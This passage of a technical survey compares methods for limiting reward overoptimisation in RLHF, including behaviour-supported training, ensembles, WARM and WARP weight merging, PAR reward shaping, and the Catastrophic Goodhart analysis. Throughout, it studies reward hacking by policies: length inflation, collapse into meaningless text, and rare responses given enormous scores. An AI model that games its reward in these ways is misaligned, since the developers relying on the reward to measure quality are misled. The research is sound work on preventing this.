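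The new method allows some large changes that a KL penalty would discourage. If the reference model chooses one of two tokens 1% of the time and the policy chooses it 99% of the time, the KL divergence for that choice is 4.5 nats. The new method does not penalise this change as long as the token is supported. It also does not penalise a response just because several reward models would disagree about it. The unusual answer C would keep its full score if all its tokens were supported, but would be penalised if even one fell below the threshold.

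Dai and colleagues checked whether the support test identifies unreliable scores by pairing responses from ordinary PPO runs with the starting model's responses. When the responses were supported, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs. When they were unsupported, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Two repeat runs showed smaller but still clear gaps, of 9 and 16 percentage points.

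The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The comparison methods included PPO with and without a KL penalty, and ensembles of four reward models that used either the minimum score or the variance penalty. Behaviour-supported training reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies. In a separate comparison with several KL penalty coefficients, its gold reward was still rising at distances where the KL-penalised runs had begun to overoptimise.

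That is good evidence that quality can keep improving at larger drift, but the comparison with ensembles is less conclusive. The four reward models differed only in their random seed, so the ensembles were again of the weaker kind. The policies trained with the variance penalty and with plain PPO both wrote answers that approached the maximum length, as one would expect if all four reward models favoured long answers.

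Dai and colleagues also trained a reward model on existing preference data instead of labels from their gold model, and used GPT-4o to judge the resulting policies. After 158 training steps, the behaviour-supported policy beat the starting model in 61.5% of comparisons. The policy trained on the lowest reward from an ensemble won 51.8%, and plain PPO won 46.8%. The test did not include a KL-penalised policy. The published algorithm includes an optional KL term, and the table of settings does not give its coefficient, so it is uncertain whether the method would work as well without an anchor.

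Keeping a policy within familiar text cannot prevent every reward hack. Lists made up about 8% of the preference data in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, so the tokens that start a list would probably count as supported, and a policy could then use lists in every answer without penalty. The choice of threshold also affects learning. Dai and colleagues got good results with thresholds from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, but learning was slower at 10⁻³, perhaps because the test rejected acceptable tokens, and at 10⁻⁷, perhaps because it allowed too many unfamiliar ones.

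### Why a cautious score does not keep answers varied

An ensemble gives each response a single score, whatever method it uses to combine its models' scores. Without a KL penalty, the best policy therefore always gives the highest-scoring response, as it would with a single reward model. With λ = 0.1 in the example, a policy that always answers with C scores 2.05, while one that alternates between A and C scores only about 2.02, even though both answers are good.

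The variance penalty does not help preserve output diversity, because it depends on how much the reward models disagree about a response, not on how often the policy gives it. A policy could give the same answer a thousand times and receive the same combined score each time.

The behaviour-supported method has the same limitation. In Dai and colleagues' proof, each idealised update puts all the probability on the supported token with the highest estimated value, so the policy usually ends up with one response per prompt. PPO takes smaller steps and may stop well before that point, but the method does not reward the policy for keeping other good responses.

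A KL penalty favours some variety. This table gives the optimal policy for the example when β = 0.1 and the reference model produces A, B and C equally often.

| Combined score | A (ordinary) | B (hack) | C (unusual) | Optimum without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 98% | 1% | always B |
| Minimum | 95% | about 0 | 5% | always A |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 34% | 11% | 56% | always C |
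| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 54% | about 0 | 46% | always A |

Combining the larger variance penalty with the KL penalty works best here. The variance penalty nearly eliminates the hack, and the KL penalty keeps both good answers in use. Taking the minimum also eliminates the hack, but it widens the gap between A and C, which leaves much less variety at the same β. Weakening the KL penalty to β = 0.01 would also reduce variety, changing the split in the last row from 54/46 to about 81/19.

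An ensemble can help diversity indirectly by making scores less noisy. Suppose two answers are equally good, but errors in a single reward model typically separate their scores by 0.2. If the errors of five reward models are independent, averaging their scores reduces the typical gap to about 0.09. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the policy would favour one answer by about 2.4 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1. This benefit depends on the errors being independent, and a penalty for disagreement between the reward models could cancel it for unusual answers.

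These experiments don't show which effect is larger. Coste, Eisenstein, Ahmed, Dai and their colleagues reported gold rewards, win rates and statistics such as answer length, but no measures of output diversity or tests of abilities outside the training task. If forgetting grows with drift, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, a more reliable reward could increase forgetting by making longer training worthwhile.

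Coste and colleagues trained one policy with a single reward model and β = 0.2, and others with ensembles and β = 0.01, all on noisy labels and without overoptimisation. Sampling each policy repeatedly on the same prompts could show whether the gain in quality came with a loss of variety. Comparing each policy with the starting model on unrelated tasks would show whether it lost earlier abilities.

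## Averaging the weights of reward models and policies

An ensemble has to run several reward models on every response. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the models' weights into a single model of the same size, and they can merge policies in the same way. The main method for merging policies, WARP, has reached higher reward than ordinary training at the same KL distance. But it keeps a KL penalty and also pulls the policy back towards its starting weights, so it changes the anchor rather than removing it. Responses also became more alike as the policies drifted from their starting point.

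### Why averaging weights can work

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that works poorly. Suppose two reward models each have one internal unit that responds to politeness and one that responds to length, but in the opposite order. Averaging them position by position produces two identical units that each respond a little to both, so the merged network can't distinguish politeness from length.

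Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network mostly avoid this problem, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, rely on a property known as linear mode connectivity. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the weights of two such models, then for any λ between 0 and 1

accuracy of [(1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂] ≥ (1 − λ) · accuracy of φ₁ + λ · accuracy of φ₂

This pattern has been observed in experiments but not proved mathematically. Ramé and colleagues confirmed it for reward models that score summaries, using 92,000 comparisons between summaries unlike those in the training data. It does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even if they begin with the same random weights.

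When two sets of weights are close together, a network's output changes roughly in proportion to the change in weights between them. The score from the averaged weights is then close to the average of the two models' scores. Weight averaging can therefore approximate an ensemble with only one model to run.

### Averaged reward models

WARM applies this idea to reward models. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned up to ten reward models on the same preference data, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings. Some of the models also started from different checkpoints of the same supervised fine-tuning run. They then averaged the weights and trained a summarisation policy on the merged model's scores.

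A larger reward model, not used in training, scored the results. When the policy trained on a single reward model, this score rose and then fell. Merging more reward models raised the peak and delayed the fall, although going from six models to ten delayed the fall further without raising the peak. Merging two models also did much better than averaging the scores of two models in an ensemble.

The language model that had labelled the preference data also compared the policies' summaries. It chose the summary from a policy trained with six merged reward models over one from a policy trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Its choices served as the experiment's gold standard because the reward models had learned to imitate them.

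Merging may do better than an ensemble because it suppresses features that only a few of the models learned. In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues suppose that each training run learns feature j with probability p_j. The feature affects the score only if the body of the network extracts it and the final layer uses it. Averaging many models' scores multiplies the feature's contribution by p_j, while averaging their weights multiplies it by p_j in the body and again in the final layer, giving p_j².

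If 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn another, an ensemble weights them 4.5 to 1 and a merged model about 20 to 1. Giving the rarer feature less relative weight helps if it is an accident of the training data, such as a memorised labelling mistake. But errors that every run learns, such as a preference for long answers, keep their full weight in a merged model, as they do in an ensemble.

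Ramé and colleagues kept a KL penalty in their reinforcement learning. The best KL coefficient was lower with merged reward models than with a single one, so it helped to let the policy drift further from the reference model. Their results support a weaker penalty, but they did not test training without one. They also did not measure output diversity or abilities outside summarisation, and a merged reward model does not reward variety any more than an ensemble does.

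### An anchor that follows the policy

Largely the same team later merged policies in *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024). The method uses a moving anchor for the KL penalty, merges separately trained policies, moves the result partway back to the starting weights, and then repeats the whole procedure.

In the first step, the KL penalty compares the policy with a running average of its own weights instead of a frozen reference model. After each training step, the anchor moves slightly towards the policy:

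θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) · θ_anchor + μ · θ_policy

With μ = 0.01, the starting model's share of the anchor falls to 37% after 100 steps and below 1% after 500. If the policy moves at a steady pace, the anchor trails it by about 100 steps. The penalty then mostly discourages rapid change and puts no limit on the total distance from the starting model.

Ramé and colleagues tested this on Gemma 7B, an open Google model, which they trained for up to 9,000 steps on conversation prompts. They stopped any run whose KL from the starting model reached 200 nats.

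| Anchor | β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps |
| Starting model | 0.01 | Reward levelled off near −0.46 |
| Starting model | 0.1 | Reward levelled off near −0.62 |
| Moving average | 0.1 | Reward rose above both of these levels |

The moving anchor matched the fixed anchor with β = 0.01 at small KL distances and kept improving after the fixed anchor had levelled off. Ramé and colleagues suggest that this is because the penalty loosens automatically as the anchor moves, and because the average of recent weights is often a better model than the latest policy, so the penalty pulls the policy towards good answers.

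All these rewards come from the reward model used in training, which was the largest available to the team, so they had no better model to provide a gold reward. Because KL rose so quickly in the run without a penalty, they concluded that this run was hacking the reward. That is plausible, but the plots cannot show how much of any gain in reward reflected better quality.

A moving anchor probably protects diversity less than a fixed one at the same β. If two good responses differ by 0.1 in reward and β is 0.1, the optimal policy under a fixed anchor multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the better response by about 2.7. With a moving anchor, the policy can increase those odds again each time the anchor moves toward it, so the penalty no longer limits the total increase. The penalty also doesn't reverse random drift between equally good answers once the anchor has drifted the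 same way.

A compromise is to pull the policy towards both its current version and the starting model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* proposes such a method, DAR, and reports a better reward–KL frontier than a fixed anchor on three datasets. But the horizontal axis differs between the methods. For DAR, it shows a mixture of the divergences from the starting model and the current policy, and the divergence from the current policy is normally small. Plotting only the divergence from the starting model might show a smaller advantage.

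### Merging separate training runs

In the second step of WARP, Ramé and colleagues train two or more policies from the same starting weights, each with its own moving anchor. The runs differ only in the order of the prompts. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that two runs make to the starting weights, and Ω the angle between these changes. The merged policy is

θ_merged = θ_start + (sin[(1 − λ)Ω] / sin Ω) · δ₁ + (sin[λΩ] / sin Ω) · δ₂

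where λ sets the balance between the runs. This is spherical interpolation, and WARP applies it separately to each of the model's 28 layers.

A plain average of two runs' weight changes would be shorter than either change, because the angle between them was close to 90°. If each change has length 1, the average has a length of about 0.71. Spherical interpolation with λ = 0.5 restores the length to 1 by multiplying each change by about 0.71 instead of 0.5. For exactly perpendicular changes, the result is the plain average made 41% longer.

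Spherical merging gave a higher reward than either original policy and slightly raised the KL from the starting model. Plain averaging improved the reward less but lowered the KL. This difference is explained by spherical merging moving further from the starting weights. When Ramé and colleagues extended the plain average further from those weights, the two methods performed similarly at low KL, although spherical merging still did better at high KL.

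Policies trained for different goals can also be merged. *Rewarded soups* (2023) trained two copies of LLaMA-7B, each on a different reward model, and interpolated between their weights. The merged policies achieved better combinations of the two rewards than linear interpolation between the original policies' rewards would predict. One merged policy matched a policy trained directly on the average of the two rewards.

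### Going part of the way back

The third step moves the merged policy back towards its starting weights:

θ_η = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_merged

Raising η from 0 to 1 moves the result from the starting model to the merged policy, so developers can produce a range of policies from one merge without further training.

As η fell from 1, KL fell proportionally more than reward did. For example, if the merged policy had gained 1 point of reward at a KL of 100 nats, at η = 0.5 it would keep more than half a point at a KL of no more than 50 nats. Ramé and colleagues prove the KL bound under the assumption that outputs change in proportion to the weights. The finding that the policy keeps more than half of the reward comes from their measurements.

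The resulting policies earned higher reward than the original runs did at the same KL during training. The advantage was much smaller when the researchers moved a single run part of the way back toward its starting point without merging it first. Averaging four checkpoints from that run did not help. The benefit thus depended on having independent runs, and it grew as the number of merged policies rose to five.

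Finally, WARP repeats the procedure. The policy at η = 0.3 becomes the starting point for the next round, so each round keeps 30% of its change. The reward–KL frontier improved over all five rounds, though by less in the later ones. The five rounds took 66,000 training steps, compared with 9,000 for a single run. This extra training may account for part of the advantage, but the fixed-anchor runs had levelled off and would probably have gained little from more steps.

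### Whether the answers got better

Because they had no gold reward, Ramé and colleagues also compared their policies' answers with those of other companies' models on new prompts. An answer scored 0.5 if slightly better than its rival, 1 if better and 1.5 if much better. Worse answers got the corresponding negative scores. The table gives average scores against two Mistral AI models.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
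|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's own release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The moving anchor alone did no better than the existing release, so most of the improvement came from the later steps. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained with a fixed anchor, so it doesn't measure how much WARP gained over ordinary KL-penalised training.

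Preference scores stopped improving after the third round, while the training reward continued to rise. Mild overoptimisation would produce this pattern, but the later declines are only 0.01 or 0.02 points and could be noise.

Answer length gave clearer evidence of reward hacking. Answers grew longer as KL increased, and third-round policies wrote longer answers than first-round policies at the same KL. To counter this, Ramé and colleagues trained one policy with a length penalty and merged it with an ordinary one. The merged policy wrote shorter answers and had a better reward–KL frontier.

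### Whether earlier abilities survived

Ramé and colleagues present WARP partly as a way to prevent forgetting. They compared the third-round policy with Gemma 7B 1.1 on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
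| BBH (varied difficult tasks) | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |

WARP scored higher on all six, so it evidently did not cause a general collapse in ability. But Gemma 7B 1.1 is a separate release with its own training, not the model WARP started from. WARP's 66.8 on GSM8K would be a loss if its starting model had scored 70, and a larger gain than the table suggests if that model had scored 50.

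The team also uses KL as evidence, treating it as a measure of forgetting. Later experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues partly support this, since KL on the training task predicted forgetting well in their small classifier. But they did not test merged models, and merging could change the relationship. Lower KL at the same reward is a reason to expect less forgetting, but it does not replace testing the old abilities.

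Lin and colleagues used weight averaging to preserve abilities earlier, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024). The "alignment tax" is the loss of general ability that can follow training on human preferences. According to Ramé and colleagues, Lin and colleagues reduced this loss by merging models, but did not use a moving anchor, several separately rewarded policies or repeated rounds. Lin and colleagues attribute the benefit to greater "feature diversity", which balances general skills against the new task. Feature diversity refers to the information a network uses internally, so an increase in it does not mean more varied responses.

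### What happens to diversity

Ramé and colleagues tested output diversity in one experiment. They generated pairs of responses from the same policy at a temperature of 0.9 and measured their similarity with BLEURT, a network that scores how closely two texts agree in meaning. They plotted similarity against KL for policies at various stages of ordinary training and at various points on the way back to the starting model.

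Similarity rose strongly with KL in both cases. This confirms that training made the responses less varied and suggests that moving back towards the starting weights recovers some variety. Ramé and colleagues argue only indirectly that WARP preserves variety, and do not claim that its policies are more varied than ordinary ones at the same KL. They reason that WARP needs less KL to reach a given reward, and that lower KL goes with more variety. If so, a developer who uses WARP to reach a modest reward can expect more diversity than ordinary training would leave, but should expect less than at the start if the model drifts further to earn more reward.

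*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that raising the weight of the KL penalty, β, from 0.05 to 0.075 in ordinary training made outputs more varied but lowered the alignment score. Adding a reward for novelty also increased diversity, without changing β or lowering the alignment score.

Simple arithmetic suggests why moving the weights partway back to their starting values may restore little variety. Suppose the logits change in proportion to the weights. The odds between two responses at η are then the starting odds raised to the power 1 − η, times the trained policy's odds raised to the power η. The table shows the result when the starting model gives responses A and B equally often and the trained policy gives A 99.99% of the time.

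| η | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 28% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Even at η = 0.3, the value WARP uses between rounds, the policy would give B only one time in 17.

The same assumption links the third step of WARP to the KL penalty. If a policy is optimal for a penalty coefficient β, moving its weights back toward their initial values and keeping a fraction η of the change gives the optimal policy for a coefficient of β/η. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.3, the result is the same as training with β ≈ 0.33. In this idealised case, the step only strengthens the anchor after training, so it could not give more diversity than a KL penalty at the same drift. Real networks are only roughly linear, so the match is unlikely to be exact.

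Merging policies from separate runs could restore more diversity. If one run has converged on response A and another on response B by chance, averaging their logits would make the two responses equally likely again. This would counteract random collapse between equally good answers, but it would not help when both runs converge on the same response, as they usually would if the starting model or the reward favoured it. Comparing the diversity of each run's policy with that of the merged policy would show which case is more common.

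### Merging before reinforcement learning

Better evidence that weight averaging can preserve diversity comes from supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of training. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied models as they were fine-tuned on mathematics. Accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. When they sampled 100 solutions to each problem, they found that the final answers, the sequence of arithmetic operations and the meaning of the text had become less varied.

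They then averaged the weights of the latest checkpoint equally with those from the end of the first pass over the data. The merged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and was also more accurate on a single attempt. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it did 5–7% better than the unmerged model when a reward model or a majority vote chose among several answers.

The gain is not merely an effect of sampling temperature. Dang and colleagues sampled the unmerged checkpoints at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6, and none reached the pass@k of the final merged model. They explain the difference with an upper limit on average pass@k:

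average pass@k ≤ 1 − [ (average error)² + variance of accuracy across problems ]^(k/2)

Further fine-tuning lowered the average error but raised the variance, because the model became almost always right on some problems and almost always wrong on others. A higher temperature lowered the variance but increased the error, while merging lowered both.

The merged model improved on both new skill and old variety, so going back towards the early checkpoint did more than trade one for the other. This is the best reason to think that averaging can do something a stronger anchor cannot. However, Dang and colleagues compared merging with early stopping and different sampling methods, not with a KL penalty towards the early checkpoint. Their pass@k results also don't show whether the merged model had more ways of solving each problem.

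Their main experiments used models with 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a broader set of mathematics, science and programming questions. On a set of competition problems, its pass@k did not fall, but for larger k it improved more slowly as training went on. Merging also raised both pass@k and single-attempt accuracy here.

Dang and colleagues then continued training with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. Models that started from merged weights improved more steadily and reached higher single-attempt accuracy with less data than models that started from the last supervised checkpoint. They also did better than models that started from an earlier checkpoint chosen for its high pass@4. A more varied starting model finds correct answers to more problems, so it has more to learn from.

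The starting point also limits how varied the final policy can be. Dang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case, the basic policy gradient method with a KL penalty keeps equally good answers in their starting proportions, so it can't make those proportions more even. The formula for the optimal policy also implies that these proportions stay the same.

Merging weights before reinforcement learning can thus let the KL penalty anchor the policy to a more varied model, but merging alone does not stop reinforcement learning from narrowing the policy again. When Dang and colleagues applied PPO to ordinary supervised checkpoints, single-attempt accuracy rose, but pass@k for larger k sometimes fell. For runs that started from merged weights, they report the gain in single-attempt accuracy, which does not show how much of the recovered variety remained after training.

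## Reshaping the reward

Reward shaping keeps the original reward model but transforms its scores before the policy update, usually so that a very high score counts for little more than a good one. In experiments with PPO, this prevented severe reward hacking that a weak KL penalty had allowed. But limiting high scores also makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward, and it does not by itself keep answers varied. Rescaling the reward using the reference model's probabilities can make several good answers equally likely, although it loosens the anchor to the reference model for high-scoring responses.

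### A reward that levels off

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose two principles. The training reward should have limits, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), follows both:

r_shaped = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

Here y_ref is the reference model's response to the same prompt. The logistic function σ turns the difference in scores into the reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would prefer the policy's response y to y_ref. This probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.95 when y scores three points higher. Fu and colleagues averaged over ten reference responses per prompt, but a single one worked about as well.

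Subtracting the reference score is necessary because only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful, so ordinary answers might score around 5 on one prompt and −5 on another. The sigmoid is almost flat at both values, so without the subtraction the policy would learn little from either prompt. In tests of several similar functions, subtracting the reference score always led to higher win rates.

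The argument for limiting rewards is that PPO's value model has more trouble predicting very large ones, and bad predictions lead to overly aggressive policy updates. Fu and colleagues prove that if every per-token reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later tokens. With their setting of γ = 0.999, this bound is one million, so the proof gives little practical assurance. Their training curves are better evidence, since the value model's error was steadier with PAR.

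The case for levelling off the reward is that high scores are less trustworthy. The reward model's preference probabilities matched win rates judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference response. Beyond that, the relationship weakened. PAR still rewards improvement there, but its slope falls from 64% of the maximum at 1.4 points to 18% at 3 points and 3% at 5. A shifted sigmoid that started flat and then rose steeply led to slow early learning, followed by reward hacking.

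Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed an earlier transformation in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They assume that a response is either good or not, and treat the centred reward, r − r_ref, as the log-odds that it is good. The training reward is the log of the probability that it is good, log σ(r − r_ref). This has diminishing returns, so raising the centred reward from 0 to 2 adds 0.57 to the training reward, but raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 0.04.

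The logarithm also changes the effect of adding several rewards together. Suppose one answer has centred scores of 3 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, while another has 8 and −2, so both raw totals are 6. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives about 91% for the first answer and 12% for the second, so a high helpfulness score no longer makes up for a low harmlessness score. Unlike PAR, this reward has no lower limit, and an answer 10 points worse than the reference scores about −10.

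### Results with PAR

Fu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma2-2B with PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.005. They compared PAR with the unshaped reward and seven other safeguards. The table gives selected results after one pass over the prompts, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. MT-Bench tests two-turn conversation.

| Reward | Win rate over the starting model, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
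|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Merged reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The policy trained on the unshaped reward had collapsed by this point. A model trained this way responded to a request for slides about chip design in aerospace with a meaningless string of technical and astronomical words.

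These results are from the end of training, and stopping the unshaped run earlier would have produced a much better model. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. In a second pass over the data, the win rate fell for merged reward models and for minimum–maximum rescaling but stayed high for PAR.

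They then trained four models on a dialogue dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero under PPO with the unshaped reward, and Llama 3.1 8B's also collapsed, while PAR kept the Llama model's win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. Two of the researchers also compared 200 pairs of answers from PAR runs. They preferred the policy's answer to the reference in 70% and 71.5% of the pairs, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

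PAR made less difference under GRPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate ended near 62% with PAR and 52% without it. DPO, which uses no shaping, reached about 74%. With Qwen3-4B, the unshaped reward did slightly better than PAR (84% vs. 81%).

MT-Bench compares ability before and after training, so the fall from 4.56 to 1.93 is a real loss, which PAR prevented. But MT-Bench tests general conversation, which is close to what the policies were learning. The rewards, win rates and benchmark scores do not show whether PAR's answers stayed varied or whether the policies kept less closely related skills.

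### Shaping strengthens the anchor

Suppose two responses score 3 and 5 points above the reference response, and the reference model gives them equally often. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.5 and no shaping, the optimal policy gives the second response more often than the first, with odds of e^(2/0.5), or about 55 to 1. The sigmoid turns the scores into 0.953 and 0.993, which reduces the gap to 0.041 and the odds to about 1.08 to 1. The next table compares this pair with two others and gives the β that would produce the same odds without shaping.

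| Scores above the reference | Odds without shaping | Odds after the sigmoid | Equivalent β without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 55 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 and 5 | 55 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 25 |

The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so applying it shrinks the reward difference between any two responses by at least a factor of four. At a fixed β, this is equivalent, for that pair, to making β at least four times as large. The effect is much greater for high scores. Comparing shaped and unshaped rewards at the same β therefore tests a stronger anchor as well as a new reward. A fairer comparison would vary β for both and compare the policies at the same KL distance.

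Fu and colleagues provide some evidence that a stronger KL penalty can achieve part of what reward shaping does. With the unshaped reward, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Lowering a ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. Their main comparison used a coefficient of 0.005, lower than both of these, so it does not establish that PAR is better than a well-chosen KL penalty.

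The good result for minimum–maximum rescaling supports the same conclusion. At any moment, this method only shifts the rewards and divides them by their range, so it affects the optimal policy exactly as a larger β would. If scores spanned 20 points, a β of 0.005 would act like 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation did not prevent the collapse, perhaps because the standard deviation is much smaller than the range, so dividing by it strengthens the anchor less. But smaller rewards also make the value model's task easier, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

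The stronger anchor may also help explain why PAR had less effect under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's lack of a value model. GRPO also scales rewards within each group, which widens the gaps that the sigmoid compressed. If half the responses in a group score 3 and half score 5, their standardised rewards are −1 and 1 with or without the sigmoid.

Shaping the reward with a fixed β favours variety because it makes the optimal policy's odds between responses more even, but the size of the effect depends on β. At the coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the optimal policy would still favour a response scoring 5 over one scoring 3 by about 3,450 to 1.

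Without a KL or entropy term, a sigmoid does not protect diversity. It is strictly increasing, so the response with the highest reward before shaping still has the highest reward after it, and the best policy always gives that response. A hard ceiling, by contrast, creates ties. If the ceiling is 5, responses that scored 5.5 and 9 earn the same reward, so the objective no longer favours the higher-scoring one. However, the response that scored 9 may be a hack, and the policy can still settle by chance on one of several tied responses.

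Passing the reward through a sigmoid changes how much each prompt influences training. Raising a poor answer's reward from −2 to 0 adds 0.38 to the shaped reward, about nine times as much as raising a good answer's from 3 to 5. Because all prompts share the same weights, this can direct more of the training towards prompts that the policy still answers badly.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

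A limited reward is especially useful if the reward model occasionally makes huge mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error. They prove that when the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the reference model while being no better than that model.

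A quantity is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Formally, for every t > 0,

e^(t·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

The policy in the proof behaves like the reference model nearly all the time, but occasionally gives a response whose reward is far too high. To add 10 points to the average reward, it could give a response overrated by 1,000 points once in every 100 responses, or one overrated by 100,000 points once in every 10,000. The resulting KL divergence is roughly the frequency of these overrated responses times the logarithm of how many times more common they are than under the reference model.

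This table applies the construction to two invented reward models. Under the reference model, the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ for the heavy-tailed reward model and e^(−x) for the light-tailed one.

| Minimum error in each hack | Frequency needed to add 10 points | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
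| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can reduce its KL almost to zero by hacking the reward less often but more severely. A larger β does not prevent this, because the penalty is β times the KL, which the policy can make arbitrarily small. Such a policy would keep nearly all of the reference model's output diversity and abilities, but it would not improve on that model.

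The theorem proves that these policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to rise together, which could bring real improvement. They also prove that, for light-tailed rewards, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided the error is independent of true quality and quality has no upper limit.

They then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random text and for ordinary model answers mostly followed roughly normal distributions, which are light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores under the larger model. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL but less than 0.03 points to the average reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, but it found no sign of the enormous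 errors that the theorem requires.

Ordinary overoptimisation therefore needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward are not independent of quality, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. Limiting the reward does not correct such errors if they occur at moderate scores.

Limiting the reward rules out the catastrophic case. If every response earns between 0 and 1, hacking in 1% of responses adds at most 0.01 to the average, however badly the reward model misjudges them. To gain more, the policy has to hack more often, which increases the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives a response with a probability of at most about one in 45,000 if the reference model gives it once in a billion attempts. At β = 0.005, the same calculation gives a bound above 1, so it doesn't limit the probability at all.

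Limiting the reward works only if developers apply the limit to each response before averaging. If they average the raw rewards first and then apply a sigmoid, a few very large scores can bring the result close to its maximum. Kwa and colleagues show that the best policies would then have a KL approaching zero, and their true quality would stay near the reference model's.

A cap can also make a good reward worse. For example, profits from share trading are heavy-tailed, so capping the reward would remove an agent's incentive to seek the largest gains and avoid the largest losses. A cap removes less of the useful information when the extreme scores are mostly errors.

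### Constrained rewards and the energy-loss penalty

Another way to avoid untrustworthy high scores is to stop increasing the reward once it reaches a target. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) combine several reward models and try to keep each one's score within the range where it is a useful guide to quality. Training adjusts a weight for each model, called a Lagrange multiplier, to satisfy this constraint. Moskovitz and colleagues report better evaluation results and propose a method that finds the targets during a single training run.

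Dai and colleagues implemented a version with one reward model as a comparison method. They first trained without a KL penalty and compared the proxy reward with the gold reward to find a target θ. They then looked for the policy closest to the reference model that reached this target, which amounts to maximising

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · ( E[r] − θ )

where training adjusts λ. Dividing by λ gives the ordinary penalised objective with β = 1/λ. In this version, the constraint is therefore an automatic way of choosing β. At the optimum, it should leave exactly as much diversity as a KL penalty that reaches the same reward.

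Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, replace the KL term with a penalty based on the network's internal activity. They define the energy of a layer's input or output as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, and energy loss as the input's energy minus the output's. During PPO training, energy loss in the final layer rose, and it rose most for responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacks. The new reward is

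r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) − η · | ΔE_SFT(x) − ΔE_policy(x) |

where ΔE is the final layer's energy loss, averaged over the tokens of a response, and η sets the size of the penalty. SFT refers to the supervised fine-tuned starting model. If its energy loss on a prompt is 200 and the policy's is 260, the policy loses 60η points.

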